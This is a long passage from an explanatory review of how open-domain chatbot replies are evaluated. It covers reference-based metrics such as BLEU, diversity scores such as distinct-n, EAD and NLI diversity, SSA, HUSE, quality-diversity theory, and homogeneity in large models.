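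One example shows how embedding metrics can go wrong. Someone on Twitter says they have never felt sadder, and the reference reply is a friendly offer to listen. The proposed reply is "i know, i 'm just so happy for you". People rated it poorly, but the embedding metrics rated it highly, probably because both replies repeat "i" and because "happy" has a similar embedding to "welcome" in the reference.

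With 100 replies per dataset, the margins of error are wide. For BLEU-2 on Twitter, the true correlation could be from about 0.17 to 0.52. The volunteers also rated only appropriateness, so a dull reply that fitted the conversation could get the top rating. The study is strong evidence that similarity to one reference is a poor measure of quality, but it doesn't test directly whether this measure penalises varied replies more than dull ones.

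### Random replies and memorised replies

Csaky and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a transformer's replies with random replies from the training data, on both Twitter and DailyDialog. The random replies are varied but chosen without regard to the message, so a useful metric should rank them last.

| Score | Trained model | Random replies |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-2 | 0.006 | 0.54 |
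| BLEU-1 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| Embedding average | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Vector extrema | 0.395 | 0.334 |
| Greedy matching | 0.591 | 0.543 |

The random replies scored highest on BLEU-2, BLEU-3, BLEU-4 and the embedding average. Smoothing probably accounts for much of the BLEU result. Long matches are rarer than short ones, so BLEU should fall as the matched word sequences get longer, but for the random replies BLEU-4 is almost twice BLEU-1. Csaky and colleagues think the result suggests that the Twitter data are of poor quality.

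The table also gives a rough check on the condition above. The trained model was so repetitive that its scores can stand in for g, and those of the random replies for m. Under vector extrema and greedy matching, the generic reply scores best unless some specific reply is more than about 10% likely, while under BLEU-4 it never scores best. The embedding average is an exception to the pattern, since it also scored the random replies higher.

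A second control concerns overfitting. On DailyDialog, the transformer's loss on held-out conversations was lowest after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps and then rose. But most of the other scores kept improving until about 100,000 steps, then stayed level until training stopped at 300,000.

| Score | At the lowest held-out loss | After 150 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.142 | 0.333 |
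| BLEU-4 | 0.119 | 0.315 |
| Embedding average | 0.540 | 0.655 |
| distinct-2 | 0.149 | 0.297 |

Similarity to the reference replies and diversity both about doubled on some measures, but this may not mean that the two are compatible. Csaky and colleagues suspect that many messages occur in both the training and the test conversations, and a model that has memorised those conversations can match the reference and still give varied replies.

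Csaky and colleagues couldn't tell whether the overfitted replies were better, and they left human ratings for later work. Other researchers had found such replies better when they read them, though sometimes too specific and off the subject. Khayrallah and Sedoc's tuned model had also gained in BLEU-4, but the judges didn't prefer it.

### Human-written references

An obvious remedy for the problem in the worked example is to collect more of the acceptable replies. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, did this for the 1,000 test conversations of DailyDialog. They cut each conversation off at every possible point, which gave 6,740 unfinished conversations, and asked crowdworkers to write four different replies to each. They discarded the work of people who consistently wrote very short replies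 or answered very quickly. Other workers then checked 100 conversations and found 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the original ones.

Each reply's score was its highest result against any of the five references. In one example, a restaurant customer asks for the bill and a model replies, "sure, i 'll grab it and be right with you." The recorded reply was "ok, how was everything ?" Human raters gave the model's reply full marks, but its BLEU-2 score against the recorded reply was 0.03. Adding the other four references, which include "i 'll be right back with it", raised the score to 0.33.

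Gupta and colleagues then measured how well automatic scores agreed with human ratings of 500 replies, again using Spearman correlation. Four models and a person had each answered 100 messages, and five crowdworkers rated how appropriate each reply was.

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
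| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Every metric improved, and BLEU went from almost no agreement to some. But none reached 0.3, so a lack of references explains only part of the problem.

Comparing models with people is more informative, because a person's reply to a message should score higher than a model's. The table shows when it did. HRED is an encoder-decoder that summarises each turn separately, and this version of the CVAE is built on HRED.

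| Metric | References | Encoder-decoder | HRED | CVAE | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | One | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| BLEU-2 | Several | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.164 |
| Vector extrema | One | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.482 |
| Vector extrema | Several | 0.619 | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.613 |
| Greedy matching | One | 0.717 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.680 |
| Greedy matching | Several | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.746 | 0.756 |

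Human replies scored below all three models on every metric shown when there was one reference, but clearly led on BLEU-2 when there were several, which is good evidence that the single reference had penalised them. On the two embedding metrics, the plain encoder-decoder stayed slightly ahead of human replies even with several references. These two results are exceptions to Gupta and colleagues' claim that human replies consistently rank first with multiple references. The condition predicts such results for metrics that give generic replies a lot of partial credit.

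Scoring each reply against its closest reference removes a penalty on variety but doesn't reward variety. In the worked example, a model that always gives the same specific reply scores 1 with all four references, the same as a model that uses all four replies. Gupta and colleagues used recall to reward coverage, as in the experiments with latent variables. If the perfect model draws four replies, it covers each reference with a probability of 1 − 0.75⁴, so its recall is 0.68. Repeating one specific reply gives a recall of 0.25, and repeating the generic reply gives 0.3.

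To test this, crowdworkers read several of a model's replies to the same message, marked the appropriate ones, and rated how much the replies differed in meaning. Recall had a correlation of 0.21 with these ratings, whether it was based on BLEU-2 or vector extrema. Distinct-2 had a correlation of −0.13, and BLEU between a model's own replies had one of −0.15, after adjusting the sign so that higher means more varied. The test somewhat favours recall, because raters had just judged which replies were appropriate and distinct-2 doesn't measure appropriateness.

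### What more references leave unsolved

The number of references needed depends on how open the message is. If K people answer independently, the chance that at least one gives a certain reply is

1 − (1 − p)^K

In the worked example, where p is 0.25, two references are enough for a specific reply to beat the generic one, with an average of 0.44 against 0.3. With 20 equally common replies it takes seven references, and with 100 it takes 36. These figures assume that the generic reply's score stays at 0.3. In practice it rises too, because each new reference is another chance for a partial match. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that extra references raise the scores of dull replies.

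In Gupta and colleagues' data, the metrics' agreement with human ratings rose steeply up to three to five references and flattened at about eight. They take this to mean that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. The levelling-off could also mean that the metrics had reached the limit of what word matching can detect, since the correlations were still low. Gupta and colleagues also suggest collecting more references for open questions. "Would you like to dance?" has fewer likely answers than "What did you do yesterday?", but both got the same number of references.

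Even a complete set of references wouldn't make word matching a good test of meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives two examples. A reply that changes only "Yes" to "No" in "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year" contradicts itself but still gets a BLEU score of 89 out of 100. A sensible reply about going every year because it's a favourite trip gets 3 against a reference with the same meaning.

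### Using the recorded reply without measuring similarity

Recorded replies can be used to evaluate a dialogue system without scoring how similar its own replies are to them. Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, examine a multiple-choice test in which a system has to pick the recorded reply out of five. The other four are random replies from the same dataset. They gave the test to 145 crowdworkers, eight volunteers with computer science training, and a neural model.

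| Share of correct first choices | Films | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66% | 74% | 53% |
| Computer science volunteers | 70% | 88% | 84% |
| Neural model | 51% | 67% | 66% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The crowdworkers' row for Ubuntu leaves out ten people who said they knew the system well but did no better than the other crowdworkers. The test distinguishes skilled people from the model, as a good test should. Even with four random alternatives, crowdworkers failed to pick the recorded film reply a third of the time. Lowe and colleagues attribute this to film lines being short and generic and to missing context, such as what is on screen. The main limitation is that the test measures whether a system recognises a good reply, and a system could do that well and still write "I don't know".

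Another option is to score a model by the probability it gives the recorded reply. In the worked example, the perfect model gives each of the four replies a probability of 0.25, so its average log probability is −1.39. A model that gives the generic reply 0.7 and each of the four 0.075 averages −2.59. The perfect model scores higher even with one reference per message, so a single reference is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one when a metric gives partial credit for similarity. This score measures a model's probabilities, not the replies it sends, which also depend on decoding.

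Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared two ways of using recorded replies to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on DailyDialog. In one, a judge model rewarded replies for matching the recorded reply's meaning and for including all its information. In the other, training raised the probability of the recorded reply. They also tried letting the model write out its reasoning before replying.

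Two annotators then compared each model's replies with the recorded ones for 100 conversations, without knowing which were which.

| Training | Average log probability of people's replies | Preferred to the person's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judged similarity | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judged similarity, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the recorded reply | −1.72 | 47.25% |
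| Probability of the recorded reply, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but people never preferred the resulting replies, which had become long and over-obliging, full of affirmations and side details. Like the generic reply in the worked example, such a reply earns some credit whatever the person said, though it does so by saying too much instead of too little. The judge was a small model, and a stronger one might have been less likely to reward such replies. Even so, judging meaning instead of matching words didn't remove the problem of aiming at a single recorded reply.

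### Scoring without references in 2025 and 2026

A judge model can also rate a reply from the conversation alone, without a reference. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used judge models, with or without references, before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period.

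Judges have mostly supplemented the older metrics. About 95% of the papers still used automatic metrics, and BLEU remained the most common in work on dialogue. Papers that used a judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human ratings, but only 37% of them reported how well the judge agreed with people.

Results differ widely among the studies that do report this. *DRE* (2025) tested language-model evaluators on open-domain chat. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters were used to rate 120 whole conversations between students and chatbots. Zhang and Traum compared two judges with two people on replies from speakers with assigned personas. Three other papers from 2026 checked their own judges: *StoryMI* on therapy conversations, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* on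 conversations with coding agents, and *MultiTalk* on spoken group conversations.

| Study | Measure of agreement with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DRE* | Correlation | About 0.75 |
| Mendonça and colleagues | Correlation, overall quality | 0.38 |
| Zhang and Traum | Correlation, overall quality | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| *StoryMI* | Correlation, progress of the conversation | 0.36 |
| *StoryMI* | Correlation, coherence and naturalness | Below 0.10 |
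| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Kappa, naturalness | 0.70 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Kappa, coherence | 0.51 |
| *MultiTalk* | Correlation, final score | 0.90 |

In studies that scored the same replies both ways, judges did better than reference matching. In *DRE*, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all stayed below 0.4. In Zhang and Traum's study, the correlations between human ratings and BLEU, ROUGE-L or word overlap ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The judges agreed with the two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.44). That study covered only 20 conversations, and one rater was an author.

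The results are weakest for specific qualities. The best system in the competition was the organisers' baseline, a Llama 3 model with a short prompt. It averaged 0.17 over ten qualities such as empathy and relevance, but the organisers ignored minus signs when they averaged, and with the signs included the figure is 0.12. All the automatic systems also favoured the chatbot from Mistral, which the students had ranked much lower. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the papers they examined, with moderately high agreement on overall quality but median correlations of about 0.4 or less for fluency and coherence.

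Some of the spread comes from whether the studies rank whole systems or rate single conversations. Ranking systems is easier, since errors average out. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* agreed only moderately with people on individual conversations, but it put 84% of pairs of systems in the right order.

A metric's agreement with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Its correlation with three experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, and its correlation with five crowdworkers was between 0.03 and 0.07. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and the gap remained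 even with a judge 64 times as large as the smallest one. The study used summaries rather than conversations, but many of the dialogue studies above rely on crowdworkers or students, so a single agreement figure may reflect the raters as much as the metric.

Judge models have biases too. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) reports that small changes to the prompt can alter the ratings and that judges tend to rate longer texts higher. This preference for length would lower the score of a bare "I don't know", but it could also reward padding. A judge that scores one conversation at a time also can't detect that a chatbot gives everyone the same reply.

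## Whether diversity scores measure variety, and whether variety costs relevance

A good reply can get a low similarity score because it differs from the reference. Diversity scores have flaws too. Distinct-n, for example, depends on how much text a system writes as well as on how varied the text is. An apparent conflict between quality and variety may therefore come from flaws in either kind of score.

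### Why distinct-n falls as the text grows

Every generated word adds one to the total, but only a word that hasn't appeared before adds to the number of different words. The table shows what to expect on average from two made-up programs, one that picks its words evenly from a list of 1,000 and one that uses only 200 of them.

| Words generated | Different words, 1,000-word program | distinct-1 | Different words, 200-word program | distinct-1 |
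|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 79 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 | 199 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.02 |

Both scores fall sharply although neither program changes. The 200-word program even looks more varied than the other if it stops after 100 words while the other continues to 1,000.

Csaky and colleagues found that distinct-1 and distinct-2 also fall for human replies from DailyDialog as the number of replies grows. They therefore recommend comparing systems only on the same test set. This makes the number of replies equal but not their length, so a system that writes longer replies is still at a disadvantage.

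Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that psychologists met this problem long before, when they used the same ratio to study the speech of children with communication disorders. A child's score dropped as the child said more.

The correction they propose, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), replaces the total number of words with the number of different words that an evenly random text of the same length would contain:

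EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different words in the replies, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The chance that one random draw misses a given word is (V − 1)/V, so the chance that all C draws miss it is that fraction to the power C. The expression in square brackets is therefore the chance that the word appears at least once.

With V at 1,000, the first program in the table scores about 1 at every length. The second scores 0.83, 0.31 and 0.20, so the correction puts the two programs in the right order but does not make the score independent of length. The score would be independent of length only if every source of text gained new words in proportion to a source that picks words evenly at random, which Liu and colleagues assume as an approximation. They found that EAD stayed stable on large collections such as film subtitles but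 declined for longer texts on Twitter, perhaps because the length limit makes people pack more into each message.

The effect of the correction also depends on the amount of text. When C is much smaller than V, EAD is almost the same as distinct-1. When C is much larger, EAD approaches N/V, the share of the vocabulary that appears anywhere in the output. More text can raise that share but never lower it, so on a very large test set EAD favors systems that write long replies.

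The team tested EAD on the replies of the ten systems that Wang and colleagues had compared in their study of adaptive label smoothing. On DailyDialog, the systems trained with the confidence penalty and with unlikelihood tied on distinct-1, at 2.35%. But the unlikelihood system wrote longer replies, averaging 9.9 words against 8.7, and used roughly 1,350 different words against 1,180. It also scored higher on EAD, at 5.23% against 4.80%, and crowdworkers rated it as more varied.

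Across all ten systems, the rank correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on DailyDialog, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on subtitles. Ten systems are too few to measure such differences well. The crowdworkers were also instructed not to count different words, on the grounds that new words are harder to add to a longer sentence. Their ratings therefore already included a correction for length.

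### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

Even a perfect count of words would treat "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" as two different replies. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, measure variety of meaning instead. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their metric takes several replies to the same message, has an NLI model compare every pair in both directions, and computes

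NLI diversity = number of contradictions − number of entailments

A pair is an entailment when the second sentence follows from the first. Neutral pairs count as zero. Five replies make 20 ordered pairs, so the score runs from −20 to 20.

Three rewordings of "I don't know" should all follow from one another and so score −6, the lowest possible score for three replies, even when their distinct-2 is at its maximum of 1. A yes, a no and "What time?" as replies to "Are you coming tonight?" score 2, because the yes and the no contradict each other in both directions and "What time?" is neutral towards both.

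The evaluation used two datasets that Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant had built to test diversity metrics. In one, crowdworkers wrote sets of five differently worded replies that either agreed or differed in meaning. In the other, a dialogue model generated sets of ten replies, with the randomness of decoding varied between sets. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the intended level of diversity.

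| Score | Sets that differ in meaning | Sets that differ in randomness |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| NLI diversity | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| NLI diversity, weighted by the model's confidence | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| NLI diversity, neutral pairs counted as diverse | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Human ratings | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Distinct-n detected random decoding very well but differences in meaning poorly. The NLI scores and a simpler method that compares embeddings of whole sentences both came close to human ratings on meaning, and their margins of error overlap.

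Most of the information in Stasaski and Hearst's metric seems to come from entailments, though they stress contradictions. The number of entailments alone correlated at −0.65 with people's diversity ratings on the first dataset, as strongly as the full metric did. The number of contradictions alone correlated at 0.46. So the metric works mainly by detecting when replies repeat one another. It can also miss variety, because "I love jazz" and "I'm learning to swim" are different answers to a question about hobbies but don't contradict each other.

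None of these scores depends on the message, so a set of replies unrelated to it could score well. Stasaski and Hearst checked relevance separately. They sampled five replies to each message, then repeatedly replaced the one that added least to the diversity score. They stopped when more than ten of the 20 comparisons between replies were contradictions, or after 20 replacements. On DailyDialog messages, the average score of DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit, rose from 4.1 to 10.2 after about six replacements. The score of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, rose from −5.6, meaning its replies mostly restated one another, to 2.5.

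BLEU against five human replies hardly changed, rising from 0.317 to 0.318 for DialoGPT and from 0.367 to 0.368 for BlenderBot. This suggests that replies can become more varied in meaning with little or no loss of relevance, at least for models that already produce varied replies when sampled. But BLEU is a weak measure of relevance, and the study had no human ratings of the new replies.

### The most varied systems came last

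The clearest case of diversity scores differing from human judgment is in the original MMI study. Li and colleagues tested the older phrase-based translation system both alone and with a neural network reranking its output. The table shows the judges' preferences on Twitter messages alongside the automatic scores.

| System | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | BLEU | Judges' preference for MMI-bidi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
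| Phrase-based, reranked | 0.101 | 0.358 | 4.44 | 0.28 |
| Phrase-based | 0.098 | 0.351 | 3.60 | 0.29 |
| MMI-bidi | 0.051 | 0.270 | 5.22 | – |
| Likelihood, greedy search | 0.032 | 0.148 | 4.51 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood, beam of 200 | 0.023 | 0.107 | 4.31 | 0.11 |

The two phrase-based systems had the highest diversity and lost to MMI-bidi by the widest margins. Plain beam search, which typically gives generic replies, lost by much less. If distinct-2 measured specificity, telling judges to prefer specific replies should have helped the phrase-based systems.

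This is probably because a system that stitches phrases together produces unusual word pairs where the phrases meet, and distinct-2 counts a clumsy pair the same as an apt one. Among the neural systems, however, those with higher diversity scores were also preferred. A higher distinct-n score is therefore more informative when both systems write equally fluent and relevant replies, but the metric can't show whether they do.

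### What people notice when replies become more specific

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, tested the cost of specificity directly by turning it up and down in one chatbot. Their model, an encoder-decoder, played an assigned persona. To control specificity, they added a bonus for rare words to the score that beam search uses:

score of a word = log p(word) + weight × rarity

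A word's rarity is log(R/c), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where R is the number of replies in the dataset and c is the number that contain the word. At a weight of 4, the rarest word gains a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over the most common one.

When someone says they are studying law, the reply from the model with a weight of 0 is "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At a weight of 3, the reply also includes a question about how long they have been studying. At 7, it includes a claim to have majored in a "spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it is a jumble of words from several languages.

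For each setting, more than 100 crowdworkers individually chatted with the model for six turns and then rated the conversation from 1 to 4. Every setting in the table also includes a control that stops the model from repeating itself.

| Weight | Average rarity | Interesting | Makes sense | Fluent | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.38 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 2.43 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.64 | 3.56 | 3.55 | 2.78 |
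| 0 | 0.18 | 2.96 | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.40 |
| People | 0.21 | 3.23 | 3.84 | 3.66 | 3.31 |

As the weight rises to 0, replies become more interesting and make more sense. From 0 to 6, they become slightly more interesting but make less sense, and at 8 everything gets worse. The model starts out less specific than people, and a weight of 4 brings it to the human level of rarity with almost no loss of sense. The trade-off between interest and sense becomes noticeable only above 4.

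Given the spread of the ratings, differences of less than about 0.25 in interest or 0.15 in sense could be due to chance, so the gain in interest is doubtful based on this table alone. See and colleagues suspected that participants had rated the chatting task rather than the chatbot, so they showed other crowdworkers two finished conversations side by side and asked which speaker was more interesting. The version with a weight of 6 beat the one with no bonus 84% of the time, and the version with a weight of 4 won 76% of the time.

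Some of the loss of sense comes from the method of control. See and colleagues also trained a version of the model that receives the desired level of specificity as an extra input, so it can learn what specific and generic replies look like. At its most generic setting, this version used words about as common as those at a weight of −4, but it scored 2.86 for interest and 3.66 for sense, close to the uncontrolled model. At a human level of rarity, it scored 2.90 and 3.59. The trained version's ratings therefore hardly depended on specificity, although it was also less convincing in the side-by-side test, winning 56% of the time.

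Pushing the model towards relevance also made its replies less sensible. With a bonus for words related to the other person's last message, the rating for sense fell from 3.73 to 3.49, and strong settings produced lists such as "espresso, latte, tea, etc." This suggests that pushing a model away from its own word probabilities harms its replies, whether the aim is variety or relevance. Similarly, Khayrallah and Sedoc found that filtering the training data made replies more interesting but less coherent.

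### Separating sense from specificity

Generic replies do very well when judges rate only whether a reply makes sense. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google showed this in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) while evaluating Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. They built a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT.

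Their remedy is to ask first whether the reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. When someone says "I love tennis", the answer "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, since it would fit dozens of other remarks. An answer that mentions Roger Federer is both. A reply that makes no sense counts as not specific, so a chatbot can't raise its score with rare but irrelevant words, whereas it can with distinct-n.

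The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. None of the trivial program's replies were specific, so its SSA is 35%. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39% of the time, and its SSA is 51%. People had an SSA of 86%, with 97% of their replies judged sensible, so about 75% must have been specific. About a quarter of human replies were therefore generic by this measure, and a chatbot that is always specific would not be more human-like.

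Specificity is harder to judge than sense. Crowdworkers agreed on it 66% of the time, compared with 76% for sense. Weighting the two equally is also a choice, and it gives the trivial program a third of the maximum score for replies with no content. The larger gap is that SSA rates one reply at a time, so a chatbot that gave every tennis fan the same reply about Federer would get full marks for specificity.

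### Measuring both at once

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) object in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that researchers often measure quality and diversity on effectively two different systems. People rate text produced by beam search, while the diversity figure comes from the probabilities the model would use for sampling. The model then seems both good and varied, although it can only be one or the other, depending on how it decodes.

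Their alternative is a guessing game. A classifier receives a reply that is equally likely to come from a person or from the model, and has to say which. The score is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is 1 if the two sources are identical, since the classifier can only guess, and 0 if they never produce the same reply. For one message, it equals

Σ min(p_human, p_model)

summed over all possible replies. Suppose people choose evenly among four replies and a model always gives the first. A judge who looks only at the replies can't tell the two apart, because everything the model says is something a person would say. A classifier that also knows the model's probabilities can attribute the other three replies to people. It errs only when a person happens to give the first reply, which is one case in eight, so the score is 0.25.

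The best classifier needs just two numbers for each reply, its probability under the model and its probability among people. The model provides the first, and Hashimoto and colleagues estimate the second by asking 20 crowdworkers how typical the reply is. On sentences from Reddit, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of each sentence's frequency. A simple classifier then labels each reply according to the 16 most similar replies. The result is HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation.

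Running the same classifier on the typicality ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further success from knowing the model's probabilities must come from a lack of diversity, which defines

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

In the four-reply example, HUSE-Q is 1 and HUSE-D is 0.25. The table gives the results for a model trained on 37 million Reddit exchanges.

| Decoding | HUSE | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) |
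|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Sampling, τ = 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The lower temperature made individual replies look almost human but removed much of their variety. Human ratings alone would have shown only the improvement. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that lowering the temperature makes the model as a whole less human-like. The evidence for conversation is weak, because the test used only 100 human and 100 generated replies. HUSE fell from 0.56 to 0.49, which amounts to seven more correct guesses out of 200. For news headlines, it fell more clearly, from 0.53 to 0.26. The study left out beam search because its variety is so low that the score would be close to zero.

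HUSE can show that a model is bad but not that it is good, since a better classifier might find differences that this one misses. It also requires 20 ratings for every reply and the model's probabilities, which companies don't always release.

### When quality and diversity add up to a distance

HUSE starts from a distance between human and generated text and splits it into quality and diversity. Li, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*, go the other way and ask when separate scores for quality and diversity combine into such a distance. Let P(x) be the probability that a person produces text x, and Q(x) the probability that the model does. They consider scores of the form

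quality = Σ Q(x) × f(P(x)), diversity = Σ g(Q(x))

The function f increases, so quality is higher when the model favours texts that people favour. The function g is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, so diversity is higher when the model spreads its probability evenly. They prove that the human distribution is always among the best possible compromises if, and only if, the two functions match in this way for some constants a > 0 and b:

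g(x) = −a × ∫₀ˣ f(u) du + bx

A weighted sum of the two scores, with weight a/(1 + a) on quality, then reaches its maximum only at Q = P. The gap between a model's sum and that maximum measures the model's distance from human text.

This is because, at the best compromise, moving a little probability from one text to another can't raise the weighted sum, so the gain from adding probability must be the same for every text. That gain is proportional to f(P(x)) − f(Q(x)) plus a constant, so it is the same for every text when Q equals P.

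One matching pair is the average log probability of the model's texts under the human distribution P, and the entropy of the model's distribution Q. Adding them with equal weights gives −KL(Q ‖ P), the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence. This sum has the same form as the quality-plus-entropy goal in the comparison of decoders, but uses log probability instead of human ratings. The table applies it to a message that people answer in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

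| Model's probabilities | Quality | Diversity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (same as people) | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 (τ = 0.5) | −0.91 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always the likeliest) | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −1.17 | 1.10 | −0.07 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 (badly trained) | −1.48 | 0.64 | −0.84 |

The badly trained model can improve on both scores at once, for example by moving to the human probabilities, but a model that already matches people can gain quality only by losing diversity, or the reverse. The first four rows show this trade-off. All four result from applying some temperature to the human distribution, and Li, Lan and colleagues show that, for this pair of scores, only distributions produced this way are best compromises.

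A model that must trade quality for diversity isn't necessarily good, and the trade-off can be real even when a model improves on both. A model that always gives the most likely reply behaves very differently from a human, yet it too can gain diversity only by losing quality. This measure of quality ranks the most probable reply highest, and that reply may well be "I don't know".

Meena offers some evidence that real chatbots had room to become both more sensible and more specific. Adiwardana and colleagues compared versions of the model and found that those that predicted human replies better also had a higher SSA, a score that rewards both qualities. Perplexity, their measure of prediction, accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. The best version scored 72%, which rose to 79% after they adjusted its decoding and added a filter.

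Scores that don't satisfy the matching condition can mislead. One popular pair uses BLEU to measure quality and Self-BLEU to measure diversity. Self-BLEU is the BLEU of a model's texts against one another, so a lower score means more varied text. Li, Lan and colleagues built a fake model that usually copies a sentence from the reference set and sometimes outputs random words. The copies earn a perfect BLEU, and the random words lower Self-BLEU. At the same level of diversity as real news text, the fake model's four-word BLEU was 0.21 higher, so a system could outscore human text on both measures by becoming less like it.

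The theorem covers text generated without a prompt, and Li, Lan and colleagues warn that it doesn't carry over directly to dialogue. Extending it to per-message diversity seems easy, because the possible replies to one message form a distribution like any other, and averaging over messages keeps the human distribution at the maximum. Corpus-level diversity is different, because a chatbot can gain relevance without losing any of it. Suppose there are four equally common messages and four replies, and people give each message its own best-fitting reply 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time. A chatbot that always gives the best-fitting reply has a quality of −0.92, compared with −1.33 for people. Its per-message diversity is zero, but across the four messages it uses all four replies equally often, as people do, so its corpus-level entropy is the same as theirs, 1.39.

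## Whether large language models still give generic replies

Some researchers think larger models and better data ended the problem of generic replies. Others think it returned in a new form, in which each reply is fluent and relevant, but a model gives nearly the same reply to a given prompt every time, and competing models give nearly the same one too.

Both answers can be true, because they concern different kinds of diversity. A chatbot that compares time to a river whenever someone asks for a metaphor about time isn't giving a generic reply in the original sense, since that reply wouldn't answer a question about dinner. Its replies can vary widely from one message to another, so its corpus-level diversity may be high while its per-message diversity is low. If many companies' models share the habit, switching to another chatbot doesn't help.

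### The first large chat models

The argument that scale reduces generic replies starts with three chatbots from 2019 and 2020. Microsoft's researchers still thought bland replies were enough of a problem in one of them, DialoGPT, to rerank candidate replies by mutual information.

Google's Meena came much closer than DialoGPT to human scores for sensibleness and specificity. Google trained it with ordinary maximum likelihood, so the old training objective doesn't inevitably lead to dull replies, at least when the system samples its candidate replies instead of using beam search.

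Facebook's BlenderBot used beam search with a minimum reply length, because short replies tended to be dull. Judges found the longer replies more engaging. This was progress on the older problem of dullness, but the model already showed the newer problem of similar replies. Stasaski and Hearst found that its replies to any one message mostly restated one another.

### The same answers within and across models

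The best-known evidence that the problem returned comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, more than half of them for creative writing, and chose 100 for their main test. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1. The researchers then compared the answers using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

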